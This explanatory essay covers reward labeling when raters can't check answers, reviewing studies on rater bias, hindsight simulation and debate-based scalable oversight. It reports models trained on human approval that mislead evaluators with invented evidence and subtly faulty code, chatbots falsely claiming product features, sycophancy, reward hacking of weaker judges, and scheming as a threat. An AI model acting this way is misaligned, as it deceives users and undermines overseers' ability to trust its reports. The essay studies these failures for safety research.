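A formal proof therefore makes a claim checkable again, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture, which is unproven, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Someone might mistakenly write it in Lean as the statement that for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with p − q ≤ 2. The mistake is easy to miss. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so any two different primes larger than n satisfy the statement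 if p is the smaller one. The statement then follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, and a rater who saw only the green check mark would label the twin prime conjecture as solved.

Someone who knows both the subject and Lean still has to read the statement and any new definitions it depends on, though the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The check also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth knowing. Most research claims have no formal version. A proof assistant can't confirm what the agents reported about personas, because that depends on how real models behave.

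### Is judging research easier than doing it?

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who won a match they could never have played in, buyers can choose a phone they couldn't build, and a bug that a critic has found is easier to confirm than to find. Leike accepts that there are exceptions, such as telling whether a scribble is someone's signature, but claims that the principle holds for academic research. This matters to his plan to have AI systems do research on AI safety.

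In support, he argues that if judging a good idea were as hard as having it, researchers couldn't convince one another of anything and everyone would have to arrive at each idea independently, which is plainly not how science works.

The studies above partly support Leike. Reviewers in the execution study spent 52.5 minutes on a project that had taken 103 hours, less than 1% of the time. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days to judge a question they had worked on for months. But judging can take much less time than doing the work and still be unreliable, as it was for the two NeurIPS committees. The reviewers could also judge the project only after somebody else had done the 103 hours of work, just as the winner in Leike's sports example can be named only after the match is over.

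Pointing out a flaw doesn't always settle a disagreement either. When the senior NeurIPS committee members saw the other committee's reviews, they conceded that the other committee was right in only 7% of their responses and stood by their own decision in 45%. Many of those disputes were about how much a weakness mattered, which is harder to confirm than a bug. Leike himself raises the objection that an AI system might learn to write proposals that look good to people and hide their flaws. He calls knowing when to trust the system's help one of the core difficulties.

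The opposing view is that the quality of research can only be judged years later. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but significant one among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

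Citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be influential. The accepted papers also had similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the result fits the other evidence. Raters can often recognize bad research, as the authors who graded the agents' papers did, and a flaw that anyone can confirm is a sound basis for a label. But the importance of competent work depends largely on what other people later do with it.

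Leike is right that researchers recognize good ideas, since otherwise the ideas wouldn't spread, but they may do so long after a rater's deadline. By 2021, the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year.

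## What training rewards when raters cannot check

A rater who can't check an answer usually still has to label it, and training uses the label whatever the rater based it on. If raters can't check whether an answer is correct, they judge it by something they can see, and the model learns to produce more of that.

Suppose one answer tells the knee patient, in three confident paragraphs, that the joint will last ten years. The other says in two lines that it probably will, but that about 30 in 100 similar patients need a new one. A rater might choose the first for reasons unrelated to this patient's knee, such as that it sounds like a specialist wrote it, that it looks thorough, or that the rater's uncle never needed surgery.

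### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much such impressions influence raters. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group scored overall quality from one to five, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

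The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions either to answer authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the responses and were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
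|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so the differences between the error rates they found are uncertain, and they concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

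Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers until the text began to repeat itself. Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complex language (0.53), although good answers may strike people as more assertive. Raters who saw an answer to a different prompt marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though its facts were no less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and then find errors to match it.

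The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that training on preferences can make a model less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with what the user already believes. A rater who expects the tram line to be late may prefer the answer that says so.

The crowdworkers missed errors even though they could have looked up most of the facts. A rater judging the two knee answers can't look up the outcome, so tone may influence the rating even more, but the experiment didn't include questions of that kind.

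### How raters treat expressed uncertainty

For many uncheckable questions, an honest answer has to express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to such answers in training. They sorted wording into hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe," expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain," and statements with neither.

In four collections of preference data, including OpenAI's comparisons from WebGPT, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters penalized doubt without rewarding explicit certainty, and plain statements did best. In a separate experiment with trivia questions, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on statements of certainty.

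Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model trained on these collections. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply consisted of a phrase such as "I think it's." Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The formula that links scores to choices implies that, with the 5.89-point gap between plain phrases and hedges, raters would choose the plain phrase 99.7% of the time.

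That penalty is far larger than the preference in the data, where raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a fraction of a point. The test phrases were also unusual because they stopped before naming a city. So the size of the penalty is doubtful, but its direction matches the human labels.

It also matches the models' behavior. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and some developers now instruct raters differently, as NVIDIA's guidelines on uncertainty show.

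### Random mistakes and shared tendencies

Raters also make mistakes unrelated to style, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. These mistakes do limited damage if they are independent and equally likely to favor either answer. For example, if raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, in favor of the correct answer. Fewer mistakes would widen the gap, but the correct answer still gets the higher reward, and a developer who collects enough labels can estimate the gap precisely.

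Errors that raters share are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't remove them. Suppose raters judge 100 answers they can't check, half of which are correct, and they approve 40% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones because the wrong ones sound more confident. They then approve 20 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so only 40% of the approved answers are correct.

With 10,000 answers, the raters approve 2,000 correct ones and 3,000 wrong ones, so the share of approved answers that are correct is still 40%. The standard error of that share falls from about 7 percentage points to 0.7, so the developer measures the raters' bias more precisely. The rejected answers would be a better training sample, since 60% of them are correct, but the developer can't know this without knowing which answers are correct.

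Asking several raters about each answer and following the majority makes the problem worse. The table gives the share of approved answers that are correct when raters vote independently. Each rater approves 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones in the middle column, and 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones in the last column.

| Raters per answer | Raters lean toward correct answers | Raters lean toward wrong answers |
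|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Voting amplifies whichever way the raters lean, so it helps correct careless mistakes but strengthens the effect of a shared preference for confident prose.

The example can also be extended to what happens after training. Suppose raters approve 70% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones, whether or not they are correct, and that 75% of the wrong answers sound confident but only 25% of the correct ones do. This produces the same approval rates as before:

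- wrong answers: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%
- correct answers: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40%

The model can now raise its reward by making every answer sound confident. If it does this and changes nothing else, raters approve 70% of its answers instead of 50%, but half of all its answers are still wrong.

Among real answers, however, confident ones may be correct more often than hedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Part of that difference probably comes from models hedging more on harder questions, which wouldn't help a rater comparing two answers to the same question. Still, confidence can carry some information, so a rater who prefers the more confident answer may do better than chance.

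Training tends to destroy that information. If the proportions in the example are reversed, so that 75% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones sound confident, raters start out approving 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Once the model sounds confident about everything, they approve 70% of both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it.

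### Raters with three minutes

In the best-known attempt to observe this in practice, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). For each passage question, the model chose between two options and argued for its choice. People without a time limit had already worked out which option was correct.

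The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward model built for the task, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own inputs.

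| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

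Correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes per passage both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the untrained model sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. The trained model argued consistently, and it invented or selected evidence that evaluators found convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved and evaluators were misled much less, so the faulty reward seemed to have caused the misleading answers.

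These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit, and think these may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does, though the reviewers still accept that optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

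Even without the bugs, the results would apply only partly to answers that no rater could check. The passage given to Wen and colleagues' evaluators contained the answer, and a more patient reader could find it, so the evaluators lacked competence only within the time allowed. Giving them an hour might have removed much of the effect, but it wouldn't in the knee example.

The same incentive exists when raters can't check answers, because it needs only a reward that depends on approval and raters whose approval doesn't follow the truth. An uncheckable answer may even be easier to get approved. A rater might catch a false claim about a passage by finding the relevant paragraph, but there is no text to check for a claim about the patient's next ten years.

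For the knee, however, calibration is more at risk than accuracy, because yes-or-no predictions can be right at most 70% of the time, which leaves limited accuracy to lose. A model could keep predicting that the knee will last, as it should, while its stated chance rises from 70% to 95% because raters like a firm answer. Wen and colleagues could detect the gap between approval and correctness because they had the correct answers. The developer of the knee model would see approval rise but have no correct answers to compare it with.

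### Judging an answer after its simulated consequences

If raters misjudge answers because they can't foresee the consequences, a developer could show them the consequences before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating those consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the conversation.

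The argument for it rests on two ways of valuing a conversation. In both, the user's utility is the total benefit from what follows, with later benefits discounted:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, r is the resulting benefit, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The two values are averages of U under different beliefs about the world:

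- foresight value: the average under the user's or rater's beliefs after the conversation
- hindsight value: the average under the simulator's beliefs, which it forms without seeing the conversation

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues assign a utility of −1 to a purchase that fails the requirement and 0 to no purchase. The utility of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1. If an honest chatbot says that none of the televisions qualifies, the customer leaves and the utility is 0.

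A dishonest answer says the cheapest television has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so a rater who shares the customer's beliefs prefers the dishonest answer. A simulator with access to the television's specifications gives the purchase a value of −1, so the rater then prefers the honest answer.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

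Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about which product to buy, which restaurant to visit and which online course to take. Each type of advice covered ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In every conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A table that only the chatbot could see listed every feature as present, absent or unspecified.

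A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied 11,000 preference labels for each setting. Its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten shopping scenarios used to check them. The chatbots were much smaller Llama models. The results below are for one of them in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
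|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction was close to its maximum, but the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight improved utility.

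The effects extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark of invented facts, a model trained only on shopping conversations averaged 0.50 with hindsight, 0.43 with immediate feedback and 0.44 with neither. *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up from July 2025, tested chatbots from Liang and colleagues' project for indifference to truth and concluded that such indifference emerges systematically when training follows people's stated preferences too closely. Because it reuses their models, it adds new measurements but does not independently replicate the training.

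Even in the shop tests above, the method has a weakness because customers learned only about the item they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had the racks, and had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. A version that gave the simulated customer full information aligned satisfaction with utility more closely.

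### The user study

Two hundred people then each used one of two shopping chatbots, the first trained on immediate feedback and the second on hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues assigned each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

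| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for labeling. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that first rating did not correlate significantly with utility.

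The study covered only shopping, and its participants were playing a role with ready-made chatbot replies. People who spend their own money may check more carefully. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that a rating given before the outcome can miss a large difference in quality. It doesn't test simulation on people, because the buyers learned the real contents of the feature table.

### When nobody can model the outcome

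Liang and colleagues make the stronger claim that hindsight helps even when the simulator is inaccurate. They reason that the simulator isn't given the conversation, so its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Raising false hopes doesn't change the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by it.

The test with the smaller simulator supports this, because utility stayed positive at 0.12 even though the simulated outcomes were less accurate. But in all three settings, a table already determined whether the customer got what they wanted. The smaller model was worse at judging the information available to it. Hindsight also gave the simulated customer new facts from a table that only the chatbot had been able to see.

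Nobody has such a table for the knee. Suppose the true probability that the patient will need a new knee is 0.3, and the simulator believes it is q. If the developer uses the Brier score on simulated outcomes, the chatbot does best by stating q, so training teaches it the simulator's belief. Its expected loss on real patients is then:

0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

If the simulator uses a probability of 40%, the real loss is 0.22, close to the minimum of 0.21. If it uses 60%, the loss is 0.30. In the second case, a chatbot that stated the true 30% would score worse in training than one that stated 60%. Simulating 10,000 patients instead of 100 wouldn't help, because the simulator would generate all of them from the same wrong probability. This error is systematic, like the raters' preference for confident prose.

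Whether simulation still helps depends on what it replaces. Suppose patients like reassurance, and training on immediate approval teaches the chatbot to say there is no chance of needing a new knee. The chatbot's real loss is then 0.21 + 0.3², which is also 0.30. In this example, replacing approval with a simulator makes the answers more accurate if the simulator is off by less than 0.3, and less accurate if it is off by more.

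If nobody can model the outcome, q could be anything. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average real loss is about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 the chatbot would get by answering "50%" every time. Even a very bad simulator removes the incentive to flatter, so the claim that an inaccurate simulator helps is right in that respect. For accuracy, the claim holds only if there is some limit on the simulator's error. A developer can estimate that error for knees from old cases with known outcomes, but not for a new implant that no patient has yet had for ten years.

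Removing the incentive to flatter still helps. If the simulator is the chatbot's own model, q is that model's estimate, and training rewards the chatbot for reporting it instead of a more pleasing number. The patient gets an honest opinion, though it contains no information the model didn't already have. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period.

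Their theoretical result doesn't fill this gap. It shows that ratings approach those of an ideal, fully informed rater as the observed outcome covers a longer period. The part of the possible benefit that remains unseen after N steps is at most γ^(N+1) of the total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 per year and N = 2, this bound is 0.95³, or about 86%, so a rater who sees only the first few years of a patient's life with a bad knee may miss most of what matters. The result also assumes that the rater observes what really happened, and a developer who can wait for that can use delayed labels and doesn't need the simulation.

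No decision depends on what de Lesseps ate for breakfast, so the simulator can only predict whether an answer would satisfy the reader. Rewards for abstaining suit that kind of question better. A proposed battery has many consequences to simulate, but a simulator that could reliably predict the battery's performance could also label the proposal directly.

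## What scalable oversight can and cannot take over

A proposed battery can be hard to judge because the rater can't follow the chemistry, or because nobody knows yet how long the battery will last. Search, code execution and critique can help with the chemistry, but the rater still has to check the whole answer. Some answers are too long or technical for any available rater to check, even with good tools. Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to produce a reliable verdict for such answers. The rater usually judges small pieces of the problem, while other models do most of the work.

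The boundary between rater aids and scalable oversight isn't sharp. A critic model that points out a bug is a rater aid. If the developer trains the critic and the answering model against each other, and the rater only settles their disagreement, the result is a simple form of debate, one of the best-known scalable oversight methods.

### Three methods and one battery

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new coating halves the rate at which a battery loses capacity. The agent tested 60 cells for six months, 30 with the coating and 30 without. The uncoated cells lost 10% of their capacity on average, and 24 of the coated cells lost an average of 5%. The agent left out the other six coated cells, which, according to the report, had faulty contacts. Those six lost 25% each. With them included, the coated average is (24 × 5 + 6 × 25)/30 = 9%, and most of the benefit disappears. The report is 200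 pages long, and the rater has an hour to check it and no training in electrochemistry.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It could work like this:

1. One model defends the claim and another opposes it. Both have the report and the laboratory's records.
2. The opponent objects that the average leaves out six cells.
3. The defender replies that those cells had faulty contacts.
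4. The opponent cites a page of the laboratory log, which shows that all six passed a contact test on the last day.
5. The rater reads that page and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model.

The rater has read one page instead of 200. A debate saves more reading as the argument gets larger. If a claim rests on ten points, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, the argument has 1,000 points at the bottom, but a debate can follow a single branch down to one of them. This assumes that the opponent can find the faulty branch, that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that the rater judges the last point correctly.

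The defender might also argue for a false conclusion in so many plausible steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites prover-estimator debate, a 2025 variant designed to reduce this risk.

In recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, the rater gets help from models that people have already trained on smaller jobs:

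1. People rate models on tasks they can judge, such as recomputing an average or listing every cell that an analysis left out.
2. The developer uses those ratings to train reward models, and uses the reward models to train helpers.
3. The rater gives the battery report to the helpers. One finds the six missing cells, and another recomputes the average as 9%.
4. The rater marks the report down. Many ratings made this way train a reward model for whole reports, which then trains a model to write better ones.
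5. That model helps people judge something larger, such as a plan for a battery factory.

This method assumes that judging a task with help is easier than doing it, which is disputed for research. It also assumes that the helpers are reliable and that the rater draws the right conclusion from their findings. If the helpers learned in the second step to accept any stated reason for leaving out data, the ratings of whole reports will contain the same mistake.

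Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, also in 2018. Here a person splits up the question:

1. The person divides "Did the coating halve the loss?" into smaller questions, such as how much capacity each group lost and which cells are missing.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into a verdict.
4. The developer trains the model to give that verdict directly.
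5. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now answer harder subquestions.

The person must ask the right questions and combine the answers properly. If nobody asks which cells are missing, every answer can be correct and the verdict can still be wrong. Small error rates can also compound. If a verdict requires 100 correct answers, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

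### Judging a probability instead of an outcome

All three methods can expose the missing cells because the laboratory recorded them. The rater lacked competence, and the models supplied it.

Now suppose the agent claims that a car battery with this coating will still have 80% of its capacity after ten years. A rater cannot verify that from the log. Like search, code execution and critique, these methods can raise a rater's accuracy toward the ceiling but not above it.

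Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the battery lasts. If one debater must argue "it will last" and the other "it won't," even an ideal judge's verdicts would teach the model to say "it will last" without expressing any doubt.

A debate between "70%" and "95%" is more useful. The debater defending 70% might point out that the laboratory kept the cells at a constant temperature, whereas a car goes through hot summers and cold winters. The rater can check this and conclude that 95% is too confident. The rater is judging how well the evidence supports the number, so this conclusion can be right even if the battery lasts ten years, as it probably will. The rater may still be unable to choose between 70% and 75%, because no document shows exactly how much the temperature difference should lower the estimate.

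For de Lesseps' breakfast, a debate could at most establish that none of the likely sources mentions it.

### Sandwiching non-experts and experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but ordinary people can't. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the model's abilities lie between those of the two groups. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a setup in which a non-expert supervises a model that can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants, and an expert can reliably evaluate the output. The researchers then measure how much worse the result is under the non-expert's supervision than under an expert's.

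Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried an early version of scalable oversight in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues described chatting as a trivial baseline and mainly wanted to show that such experiments were feasible.

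The result doesn't hold for every task. Recchia and colleagues found that their participants gained no accuracy from researching GPT-4's answers. They also cite earlier work on consultancy, in which a model argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

### Debate experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. Other judges took part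 in a consultancy, where they could question a single model.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. But the individual judges started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. They ended 7.6 points above chance, a margin that could still be luck because the five human experiments averaged only about 100 participants each. The group votes look better, but they reuse judgments from the other experiments, so they aren't a separate test.

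Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments reached that level. A developer could keep only those labels, but would then discard most of the data.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that the larger models had probably already learned many of the facts.

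This fits 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. But with the ten-year battery claim, the debaters also lack the information needed to check it.

Like other raters, debate judges are vulnerable to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

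### Training with a weaker judge

These experiments used models without further training, but Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and also argued against them as a critic. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If it sided with the solution six of the eight times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, apart from any penalties for format or length.

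The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose during training while the solver's accuracy eventually fell, because the solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there much longer. The peaks were 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

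(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider the longer-lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. They could diagnose the problem partly because they had an answer key, which a developer working on ten-year forecasts wouldn't have.

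*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests when a critic helps, based on tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

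If the rule does hold, though, it limits how much a critic can help with forecasts. A critic can't be more accurate than the ceiling, so once the judge reaches 70% on the knee question, a better critic can't raise the judge's accuracy. Below the ceiling, debate could still help. In the same experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the developer only wants a better label and isn't training the debaters.

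Older evidence is also favorable but limited. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

All these studies scored the judges on questions with known answers, such as mystery stories with a published solution, because accuracy could not be calculated otherwise. The studies therefore measure how well oversight makes up for missing competence. A developer could test forecasts by running debates about events after the models' training data ended, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing Brier scores with and without debate. This would show whether debate improves forecasts a few months ahead, but not whether it improves forecasts ten years ahead.

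According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no one has publicly documented a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that these methods may fail on some of the research where people most want them. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is a co-author. The paper considers a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

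1. The plan has to produce a trustworthy probability that the next system isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because the decisive test would give the system a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean.
3. Crisp tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, don't, and on some of them human judgment is systematically flawed.
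4. Training on human approval will therefore leave errors in the research, especially those that reviewers are least likely to notice.
5. Scalable oversight can split a fuzzy task into parts, but some of the parts will still require difficult judgment.
6. Existing methods also have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.
7. So a safety assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

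The third premise concerns fuzzy tasks where people reliably make mistakes, and the paper gives examples from the history of science. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can easily tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the criteria.

The paper's example for the fifth premise is the question of how relevant an experiment on one deliberately flawed model is to whether another system is scheming. Experts could disagree about the answer even after reading everything. Debate, recursive reward modeling and amplification all depend on one person being able to judge each part clearly and correctly. According to the paper, splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true is an open question.

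To illustrate the sixth premise, suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that a system is safe and reads ten papers, each of which doubles the odds of safety. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. After reading them, the reviewer still thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability goes back to 50%. The chance that the system is safe is then:

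0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The risk is now about 10%, a hundred times higher, though each paper may be correct about its own uncertainty.

In the battery debate, the opponent won by refuting one step. Here there may be no false step, because the mistake lies in how the reviewer combines the papers. Debate can still help, since an opponent could point out that all ten papers share a theory. But the judge then has to decide whether the theory has a 2% or 20% chance of being wrong, and the opponent can't cite a log page that settles it.

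The paper suggests that methods from forecasting and safety cases might help. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, and the people who write them, like forecasters, also have to combine judgments that may share a flaw. The paper also proposes testing new forms of oversight on tasks where experts know the answer. These tests would again mainly measure whether the new oversight makes up for missing competence.

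### Training on easy cases

A developer could train a model on easy cases instead of judging the hard ones, and hope that what it learns carries over, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. For example, a model trained to recognize correct five-page battery reports might also recognize correct 200-page ones. Two methods from earlier sections also depend on this kind of generalization. In one, a developer trains a model on forecasts that resolve within weeks and then asks it for ten-year forecasts. In the other, a developer uses questions with known answers to train a model to say "I don't know", and then asks it about facts that can't be found.

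Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels at all. It tries to bring out what the model already represents as true by looking for patterns that truth should have, such as consistency. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a small classifier called a probe on the model's internal activity. The probe sees the same claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no," and gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂. Training minimizes:

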